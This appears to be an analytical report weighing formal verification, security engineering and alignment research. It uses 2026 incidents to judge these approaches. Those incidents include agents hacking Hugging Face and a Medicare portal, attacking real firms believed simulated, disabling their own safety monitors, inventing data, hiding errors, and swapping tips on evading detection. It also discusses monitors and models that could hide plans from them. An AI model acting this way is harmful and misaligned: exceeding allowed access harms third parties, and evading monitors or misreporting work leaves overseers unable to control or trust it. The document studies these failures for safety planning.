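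OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The test was meant to show what the models could do without those safeguards, so adding them would have defeated its purpose, but monitoring would not have. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

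Security engineering, mostly monitoring and tighter isolation, probably had the best chance of preventing this accident. I am wary of the "more than a day" figure, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and the independent investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards.

OpenAI's staff also let the tests continue despite warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. A better alarm would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitors can also fail, as in October, when two agents doing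 internal coding work disabled or weakened theirs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

Better alignment could also have prevented the attack. Some agents read the message board, described the hacking as unethical and took no part. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. But alignment training would have had to work on nearly all of the 1,200 agents, and nobody yet knows how to make it that reliable.

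### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

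In these incidents φ was false from the start, so no agent had to break through any barrier. A proof about the test would probably have assumed there was no connection, so it would not have applied. Judging by the published account, security engineers could almost certainly have prevented all three incidents by checking for a connection before each test, with almost no effort. Testing the models' behaviour would have been a poor substitute, because the incidents involved six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A trial of 1,000 typical runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one.

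Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That fits two of them better than the third:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.
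- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Opus 4.7's four runs were the most harmful and would count as an alignment failure by almost any definition. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

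Anthropic also thinks the models might not have gone online if its instructions had said which systems were off limits. Clear instructions help, but a test by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests they are not enough by themselves. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access, told them which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. OpenAI reports 19 events in which agents still went beyond the intended boundary, two involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

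### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicines in Australia when a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the restrictions, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal holds no individual medical or financial records.

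OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. It sent the notice to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The agency then took five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

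The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the mailbox. His government set up a task force to consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law is adequate for AI agents. The investigation will also examine why government systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Three other Australian agencies may have been affected.

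The failure began with the requirement, because OpenAI wanted an answer found by legitimate means and the agent pursued the answer without regard to the means. Alignment researchers could train agents to accept a refusal, but the rule is hard to state because users often want an agent to try another public page when the first is blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that this boundary is difficult to draw during training.

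Security engineers at OpenAI had the easier option of keeping the test off the live internet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company has since done this for training and evaluation. An agent that works from saved copies of websites can't break into the originals, although the test becomes less realistic. This precaution would very probably have prevented the Medicare breach, but it wouldn't protect a website from an agent that a customer sends to the live internet. In that case, alignment and the website's own defences matter more.

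Nobody has published how the agent got in, so we can't say whether a formally verified portal would have kept it out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need to find the causes of such incidents, including activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face agents, including their reasoning, but the public has nothing comparable for the Medicare incident.

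### OpenAI's 19 published cases

OpenAI started publishing reports of misbehaving models on 16 September, releasing the first six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By 16 October it had published 19. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The table gives a selection from Forlini and from TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

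| What the model did | What failed | Work most likely to have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | Requirement; the website's barrier | Security (no live internet in tests) |
| Paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Requirement | Security in tests, alignment elsewhere |
| Left messages for other agents on a file-sharing website | Barrier | Security |
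| Hid its errors from a user and invented historical data | Requirement | Alignment |
| Tried to upload fraudulent reports while grading another model's test | Requirement | Alignment |

The fourth case shows the need for alignment most clearly. When a model invents figures, the harm is in the answer, which a barrier has to let through. A person could check the answer, but only by redoing much of the work.

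In the hospital case, the agent's reasoning included the question of whether its actions were "ethical" several times, but it went ahead. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio has argued that such habits form when a scoring program misses cheating and rewards it. Alignment research on better graders might therefore have prevented several of these incidents, but the published reports don't include the training data needed to check this.

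The 19 cases do not reliably show how often each kind of failure happens. OpenAI says that its reports neither measure frequency nor cover every known case, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Outsiders were the first to disclose some incidents. Independent researchers reported that AI agents, many using names that referred to OpenAI, had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating and avoiding detection (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had known about the edits and chosen not to disclose them. The research lab Transluce found a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, as Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports.

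OpenAI's search for incidents probably finds security failures more easily than other kinds. The company has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). It began the review because of a break-in, and break-ins leave traces on other people's computers. If a review finds 80% of break-ins but only 20% of quieter failures, such as subtly bad advice, then 20 break-ins and 15 quieter failures would appear as 16 and three. Break-ins would make up 84% of the published cases but only 57% of the actual ones.

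METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on more sources and lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. This sample also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded.

Mild incidents may also differ from severe ones. The Hugging Face agents wrote out their plans in plain language, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated grader. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works well on such agents, but it might do much worse on a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. A severe accident would be more likely to involve such a model.

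### The cost of the remedies

OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to monitoring. Altman gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much went to each. The simplest measures, such as checking a test's connection or removing a server, would have prevented a surprisingly large share of the break-ins.

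Mowshowitz, discussing another of OpenAI's disclosures, accepts containment as a useful extra layer but objects that it leaves the main problem unsolved, because a model that gets around its restrictions whenever it can is still misaligned and the barrier has to hold every time. The incidents support this to some extent, since the Hugging Face agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested. They also show why companies use barriers first. OpenAI could remove a server in days, but it is still working out how to train agents to respect unwritten limits.

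## Expert ratings of importance, neglectedness and tractability

The companies and funders discussed so far mostly divided their effort without scoring the three kinds of research on a common scale. The largest attempt to do so came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Delaney and colleagues counted the AI companies' papers. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure.

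### How the 2025 survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of them authors of papers that exemplified one of the areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise. They then said how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with two statements about each area in the category:

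- Importance: solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. They left out 29 areas that fewer than three people had rated on either statement, and ranked the other 76. Robot safety was among the 29, so the survey has no score for the research closest to the Tallinn delivery robot.

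The table lists the areas most directly related to the three kinds of research, grouped by the failure each area is mainly meant to prevent.

| Kind of work | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank (of 76) | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Verifiable AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 | 12 |
| Formal verification | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 | 11 |
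| Security engineering | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 9 |
| Security engineering | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 | 4 |
| Security engineering | Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 | 7 |
| Security engineering | Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 | 6–7 |
| Security engineering | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 | 4 |
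| Security engineering | Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 | 4 |
| Value alignment | Validating interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 | 7–8 |
| Value alignment | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 | 10 |
| Value alignment | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 | 8 |
| Value alignment | Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 47 | 9 |
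| Value alignment | Learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 69 | 10 |

Formal verification came 54th largely because the raters thought it less important than every security area in the table and every alignment area except AI feedback. Critics usually object that proofs about AI are intractable, but the raters considered formal verification slightly more tractable than access control or supply-chain security.

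The low rank applies to proofs about AI models themselves, such as a proof that a model will resist inputs designed to fool it. Proofs about the ordinary software around a model mostly fall elsewhere in the survey. For instance, its description of work on protecting model weights includes formally verified procedures for handling encryption keys. Rank 54 therefore has little bearing on ARIA's current investment in verified software for containing agents.

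### Security: important but expensive

Three of the four people who rated access control gave it the highest possible score for importance, and the fourth gave it a 4. Access control includes measures such as requiring several people to approve any access to a model's weights. Supply-chain security means checking where every chip and piece of software came from, and confidential computing means running a model in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Six of the nine areas whose importance ratings most exceeded their tractability ratings were in security engineering.

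A low tractability score here means that $10 million would achieve little, not that nobody knows how to do the work. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 50 person-years. At the rate ARIA reports for the seL4 kernel, that is enough to verify about 17,000 lines of code, a little under twice the size of seL4. AI tools have since made such proofs cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their budget and time limit put larger projects at a disadvantage, and suggested that governments fund the security work over two to five years.

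The importance scores are also a poor guide to preventing accidents, because "severe harm from AI" includes misuse. Access control, as the survey describes it, and much of confidential computing mainly prevent theft. The security areas closest to the 2026 agent incidents are monitoring, control and stopping a model from copying itself out, and the first two scored well. Monitoring agents came fourth overall, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents also put all six areas on interactions between AI agents, including one on detecting collusion, in the top 18, which looks prescient after 1,200 agents shared a message board.

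### The alignment methods

The alignment areas in the table range from 13th to 69th place, and the lower three are quite different methods.

Eliciting latent knowledge means finding out what a model has worked out internally but doesn't report. Researchers who could do this reliably might have caught the OpenAI model that invented historical data, because its internal activity might have shown that it was treating the figures as made up. Raters thought this research very important but were only mildly confident that $10 million would help.

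In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it to answer even harder questions. If this works, nobody has to judge an answer that is too difficult to follow. But mistakes can accumulate. If a question splits into ten parts and the assistant gets each part right 99% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time.

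Learning from AI feedback, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, was rated near the bottom even though companies use it widely. Raters may have seen it as an improvement to products that does little about catastrophes, or they may have thought companies already spend so much on it that another $10 million would hardly matter. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Why evaluation and monitoring came first

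Six of the ten highest-ranked areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon. Research on forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with scores of 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

The five areas on which respondents disagreed least all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. O'Brien and colleagues noted that such areas tend to have well-defined aims and a clear path to a usable result. This may also help to explain their high scores.

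The wording of the questions probably helped evaluations too. Respondents had to say whether two years of funding would bring *measurable* progress, and it is easier to count new tests than to show that a model's goals have improved. The importance question also asked people to imagine that someone had put the results to use. That is a large assumption for evaluations, because a test prevents an accident only if somebody acts on the result. For example, OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents on 27 June and let the testing continue.

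O'Brien and colleagues concluded that this work is still underfunded relative to its importance, but their evidence is fairly thin. They cited individual grants, such as $25 million from Open Philanthropy for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, but gave no total for the field. Only five of the 31 respondents who favoured such areas named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. One respondent worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities could help developers create dangerous ones.

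### The disagreement about verifiable architectures

"Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" split the respondents more than any other area. The survey's description covers guaranteed safe AI and other designs that engineers could check mathematically. O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings as well as their averages, and with only 12 raters this is enough to work backwards to the answers. On tractability, the 12 ratings *x* must satisfy

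$$\sum x_i = 40, \qquad \sum x_i^2 = 166$$

Only one set of whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 fits the reported figures. Five people gave a 5, one gave a 4, two gave a 3, one gave a 2 and three gave a 1, so only three of the 12 ratings were within a point of the 3.33 average. On importance, two sets of ratings fit. In both, at least seven people gave a 5, three or four gave a 1 or a 2, and nobody gave a 3.

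Respondents' reasons for these scores aren't public. O'Brien and colleagues noted that people disagreed most about building safety mechanisms, as opposed to evaluating risks, and about projects that span several technical fields. Both apply here. But the description may also have caused some of the split, because it groups ambitious and modest projects together. The same respondent could reasonably give a 5 when thinking of a gatekeeper for a power grid and a 1 when thinking of a chatbot. Ammann and Dickson disagree about a great deal, but both would accept that these are very different problems.

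Experts were divided over verification and also over feature and circuit analysis, the branch of interpretability that tries to identify what small parts of a neural network do. Feature and circuit analysis drew the second-most disagreement, and AI companies have funded it heavily.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Many of the averages come from three or four people, and no area received more than 16 ratings. Scores in the middle of the table are also very close together, with the product falling only from 14.6 in 31st place to 11.8 in 54th. Access control ranked 44th with four raters. If a fifth had also given it a 5 for importance, and a 5 for tractability, its product would have risen to 15.4 and it would have ranked 26th. With a 5 for importance and a 1 for tractability, it would have fallen to 55th, one place below formal verification's current rank.

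The ranks are precise enough only for broad comparisons. It seems safe to say that these respondents preferred monitoring agents to formal verification, since the gap is large and about ten people rated each. It is unclear whether they preferred eliciting latent knowledge to access control.

Experts were also rating their own fields, which may have raised the scores. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. This is roughly what one would expect of people assessing the subject they chose to work on, though O'Brien and colleagues took it as a sign of broad optimism. The bias may be weaker for formal verification, because its category also included decision theory and other theoretical topics, and some of the 11 raters may have specialised in those. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check the raters' specialisms.

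Agreement scores also can't replace the quantities in the three-factor formula, because a scale that stops at 5 can't show that one problem matters a hundred times as much as another.

The survey didn't ask about neglectedness, but its tractability question partly captures it. An extra $10 million goes less far in a crowded field, so a respondent who knew the budgets would have given that field a lower tractability score. If respondents did this, a funder who multiplied the product of the survey's scores by a separate neglectedness score would count neglectedness twice. It's unclear how many respondents knew the budgets or thought about them.

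### Neglectedness in the tables of 2021 and 2022

Two older tables do rate neglectedness. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) gave each of 12 problems one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) revised the list. Both papers appeared before ChatGPT, so they are mainly of historical interest. In the 2021 version, a problem scored one point for neglectedness if it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and three if few papers on it appeared there. One point for tractability meant that even a large effort probably wouldn't achieve much yet, and three meant there were obvious easy gains.

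These are five of the 12 ratings from 2022:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (including interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyber-defence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered adversarial robustness important for alignment as well as security. If developers train an AI system to earn high scores from a model of human values, the system has the same incentive as an attacker to find that model's mistakes. But the topic was already crowded, so one more researcher would add little. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a crowded problem can have neglected parts, such as robustness to unforeseen kinds of attack.

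Value clarification means building AI systems that can do moral philosophy, so that people can find flaws in their values before powerful systems make those values hard to change. Few people worked on it, and it scored only one point for tractability in both papers. According to the 2021 paper, such a score can reflect either unresolved conceptual problems or a need for far more capable AI. Its importance score rose from two to three in the second paper, probably because that paper focused on permanent catastrophes, including one in which a particular group's values become locked in.

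The cyber-defence rating has had the clearest test since. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI could find security flaws and write the patches, when there was very little such research. The three points for tractability held up well, as Glasswing found thousands of flaws. The three points for neglectedness are out of date, at least for finding flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that neglected problems would suddenly become crowded if everyone followed such a table. Honest AI had not become crowded by mid-2024, when it accounted for only three of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

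Neither table has a row for formal verification. In the 2021 paper it appears only within robustness, as certificates that small changes to an input can't alter a model's answer. The two papers contain some likely reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems lack the separate, self-contained parts that make ordinary software manageable, and such parts are what allowed Russell and colleagues to chain guarantees together. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought total reliability impossible in the real world and preferred to count "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has

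$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines of reliability, so 99.99% is four nines, and each additional nine means a tenfold reduction in failures. On this view, safeguards that add a nine are worth having even if nobody can prove anything about them. But a missing row isn't a low rating, and these tables give no estimate of how neglected or tractable verification was.

The ratings are the judgement of a few people, who called the values rough estimates. The table is best read as their informed opinion about where a machine-learning researcher could contribute in 2022.

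### Ratings from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 survey, although several groups have asked experts related questions. The closest study is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. It ranks only AI security projects, so it can't help a funder choose between security and alignment.

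Formal verification does better here than it did in 2025. Proving security properties, such as that a model can't send data out without permission, came ninth for importance. The 2025 area mostly left out this kind of proof about surrounding software. Rules for what agents may access came third, and confidential computing fourth.

The ranking by cost-effectiveness is very different. The top three projects were an online library of security resources, specifications for high-quality attack tests, and playbooks for responding to incidents, all of which are cheap to write. The project closest to the accidents of 2026, a study of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on, came fifth. As in 2025, the security work that experts thought most important was mostly not what they considered the best use of a small budget.

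Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them would gain from their recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which supplied the environments in Anthropic's mistaken attacks and sells the kind of attack test that ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Another co-founded a start-up whose products fit the recommendations on agent permissions and formal verification. Independent reviewers at RAND knew about these interests and checked whether the method favoured them. That reduces the concern, but there is still reason to give those items slightly less weight.

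*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much larger study, ranks AI risks instead of research. It reports the views of 272 experts on how severe the risks are and who is responsible for them. The experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study didn't cover whether anyone could reduce the risks, and it recommends a separate survey on the effectiveness and tractability of remedies.

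*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a February 2026 poll of 59 people at a conference on existential risk. Respondents could pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. Respondents also leaned very slightly against directing more resources towards addressing the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned in favour. Commenters pointed out that the question was ambiguous, since some people may have been dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. One commenter also objected that the organisers had selected heavily for people who shared one cluster of views.

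The poll doesn't separate the three kinds of research, but attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of skilled people more than of money. If they were right, an extra $10 million would achieve less in two years than respondents assumed in their 2025 scores. The difference would be largest in areas like verification and hardware security, where new staff take years to train.

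## Whether the present balance is justified

The present balance among formal verification, security engineering and value alignment is the total of many separate decisions, mostly by people choosing between proposals, products or research topics. Nobody has ever allocated effort across the whole field. The balance leans heavily towards alignment, and verification gets very little effort outside one British programme.

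### Who decided, and by what criterion

| Case | Who decided | Main criterion | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | Panels of reviewers | Quality of proposals, breadth | By money: 80% alignment, 16% verification, 4% security |
| AI companies' papers, 2022–24 | Managers and researchers | Usefulness, reputation, regulation | By papers: at least 71% alignment, at most 3% verification; most security work unpublished |
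| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | The funder's staff | Failures nobody is trying to cause; what staff could judge | By research areas: 18 alignment, 2 security, 0 verification |
| AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Officials and expert reviewers | Expert review within set priorities | £27 million for alignment and containment together |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, 2024–27 | Programme directors | An approach few others funded; later, urgency | £59 million for verification, over a third of it now for cybersecurity |
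| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Anthropic | A head start for defenders | Up to $100 million in credits, all for security |
| Response to the 2026 agent incidents | OpenAI | Preventing a repeat quickly | More computing power for alignment research and monitoring, no figures |
| Expert survey, 2025 | 53 researchers | Importance × progress from $10 million | By rank of 76: monitoring of agents 4th, formal verification 54th |

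The last column has no meaningful total because it measures money in some rows and papers, areas or ranks in others. Delaney and colleagues inferred the companies' criterion from the incentives companies face.

In most of these cases, people favoured work they knew how to judge or stood to gain from. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. The companies published most on human feedback, which also makes chatbots easier to sell. Verification got a large budget only at ARIA, where the first director had designed the programme around it.

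Funders differed in whether they considered what others would do anyway. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award because it expected the companies to train proof-writing models themselves, and Open Philanthropy left conventional computer security to the security industry. Delaney and colleagues counted company papers to help outside funders make such judgements, and suggested making different bets from the companies'. The 2015 reviewers mostly judged proposals on their merits, which is a reasonable way to find good projects but does little to identify neglected ones.

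### The best split when returns are logarithmic

A simple model provides a benchmark for these splits. Suppose the field has a total effort *B* and puts *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ into the three kinds of research. Returns are logarithmic, and a weight *w* sets how much good each doubling of effort does in one kind. Apart from a constant, the total good done is

$$G = w_1 \ln x_1 + w_2 \ln x_2 + w_3 \ln x_3, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = B$$

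One more unit of effort in kind *i* adds about *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. At the best split the next unit does equal good everywhere, so *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ has the same value λ (lambda) for all three, and *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/λ. Since the three amounts add up to *B*,

$$\frac{x_i}{B} = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

The best split funds each area in proportion to its weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a budget of $60 million divides into $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. In the three-factor formula, an area's weight *w* is its importance times its tractability, and its neglectedness is 1/*x*, where *x* is its funding.

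Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are a good first guess for any field made up of many different problems. For example, spending on new medicines in the United States has grown exponentially, while the number of newly approved drugs has grown only linearly. The rule is least reliable at the very start and end of a field. Early returns may be higher. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones.

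The best available weights come from the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who multiplied importance by tractability. Across the 13 areas that belong most clearly to one kind of research, the average product is 12.4 for verification, 15.0 for security and 13.4 for alignment. With these weights, the model gives verification 30% of the effort, security 37% and alignment 33%. Using only the highest-scoring area of each kind gives 26%, 39% and 35%. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the average weights, or 28%, 40% and 32%. All three results are close to an equal split.

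Actual effort is far from evenly split between alignment and verification. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on iterative alignment, and Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* page gives a figure of 10 to 100 for guaranteed safe AI. The ratio is therefore at least five to one and perhaps more than fifty to one. Under the model, that ratio is right only if alignment's weight is five to fifty times that of verification, but the survey's weights for the two are within 10% of each other. Many of the 500 are product staff, and if only a fifth of them count, the ratio falls to between one and ten to one. But that count leaves out interpretability and every other branch of alignment, so the gap is almost certainly real.

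### What breaks the calculation

A respondent who gives one area a 4 and another a 2 doesn't necessarily think the first is twice as valuable. If each extra point on either scale meant ten times as much value, the same averages for the highest-scoring areas would give security 75% of the effort, alignment 23% and verification under 2%. The same answers can therefore support giving verification a quarter of the effort, if scores are read as ratios, or almost none. Neither reading supports giving alignment more than security.

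A second problem could reverse the conclusion. If respondents allowed for each area's existing funding when they rated tractability, their scores estimate the value of the next dollar, *w*/*x*, rather than *w*. Similar scores would then mean that the next dollar does about as much good in each area, which is the model's condition for the best split, and the present balance would be roughly right. A better survey would ask how much good doubling the effort in each area would do and, separately, how much effort there is now.

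The rule also fails when research yields nothing below a minimum amount of effort. Suppose a proof needs 30 person-years, about what seL4 took. A funder who splits 60 person-years equally among the three areas puts 20 into verification and gets nothing for them. That funder should put in at least 30 or none. The proportional split is therefore a guide for the field as a whole, and an individual donor will usually do better by funding whatever the field lacks most.

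The largest gap in the data is that no dataset counts all three kinds of research together. Both Arb Research's review and the count by Delaney and colleagues leave out most security work. An independent classification of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences found 2,328 on AI safety between 2019 and 2026, including 657 on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and nine on control, but formal verification isn't among its 17 categories. Measuring the real split would require combining figures for company staffing, government budgets and the relevant part of the security industry, and nobody outside the companies can see their staffing figures.

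### Links in a chain and independent barriers

The model above adds up the benefits of each kind of research as if they addressed separate problems. In practice they often aim to prevent the same accident, so the value of each depends on how the others fail.

Some safety measures work only if formal verification, security and value alignment all succeed. A gatekeeper protects people only if its proof is valid for the real world, nobody goes around it, and its requirement matches what people want. If these conditions were independent and had chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that all three hold would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27.

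In other cases, any one of the three is enough to prevent a failure. An agent escapes from a test only if it tries to, the monitors miss it, and the software that confines it has a flaw. If the verified software fails with probability 0.1, the monitors with probability 0.4 and alignment with probability 0.5, and the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. The table shows how this changes when one of the three failure probabilities falls by 0.1.

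| Improvement | Chance of safety if all three must hold | Chance of an accident if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2% |
| Verification, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 30% | 0% |
| Security, from 0.6 to 0.7 | 31.5% | 1.5% |
| Alignment, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 32.4% | 1.6% |

Whether the weakest of the three areas should get the next improvement depends on how they combine. If safety requires all three to hold, improving the weakest helps most. But if they are independent barriers, any one of which can prevent a disaster, the same reduction in a barrier's chance of failure helps most when applied to the strongest. So a funder who is sure that alignment is the weakest area can't conclude from that alone that it should get the money.

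The second column overstates the case for verification, however, because going from 0.9 to 1.0 means eliminating every failure. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, address this problem for risks that must pass through several layers of defence. Halving the failure rate of any layer halves the total, so they recommend comparing relative changes and putting money wherever a halving is cheapest. They add that a failure rate close to 100% is usually very hard to halve. A sandbox fails about 100% of the time against an AI system that invents data in an answer, so more money for sandboxes would not help prevent that accident.

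The relative rule leads back to the proportional split. Suppose that the failure rate of barrier *i* falls in proportion to *x*ᵢ raised to the power −*a*ᵢ. The chance of an accident is then

$$P = C\, x_1^{-a_1} x_2^{-a_2} x_3^{-a_3}, \qquad \ln P = \ln C - \sum_i a_i \ln x_i$$

Minimising *P* means maximising the sum of *a*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, so the best shares of effort are proportional to the *a*ᵢ. If doubling the effort halves security's failures (*a* = 1) but cuts the failures of the other two by only about 30% (*a* = 0.5), security should get half the effort and the others a quarter each. This split doesn't depend on the starting failure rates, or on which barrier is weakest. Unlike survey scores, the *a*ᵢ are measurable, at least for security, where researchers could track how often red teams get through as a defence budget grows.

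All of this assumes that the barriers fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques and found that the cheap ones (feedback from people, feedback from AI systems, and weak models supervising stronger ones) share almost all their failure modes. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalises badly from its alignment training. The exception is Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is working on, which Dung and Mai expect to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

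Some researchers conclude that the field should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. In a hypothetical example, two alignment methods each fail about 10% of the time. A fifth of those failures have a common cause that defeats both methods, and the rest are independent, so the methods fail together about 2.6% of the time. Replacing the second method with a barrier that fails twice as often, but for unrelated reasons, lowers the joint failure rate to 2%.

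Dung and Mai didn't analyse monitoring or proofs about software, though they suggest that such different approaches are promising for the same reason. A flaw in an operating system has nothing to do with how a model generalises, so on this argument verified containment should be worth more than its own reliability suggests. But the two kinds of failure aren't fully independent. A model skilled enough to deceive its graders may also be skilled enough to find the flaw, and a model trying to escape will search for it. Misalignment therefore makes containment more likely to fail in the cases where it is needed.

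### The case for putting alignment first

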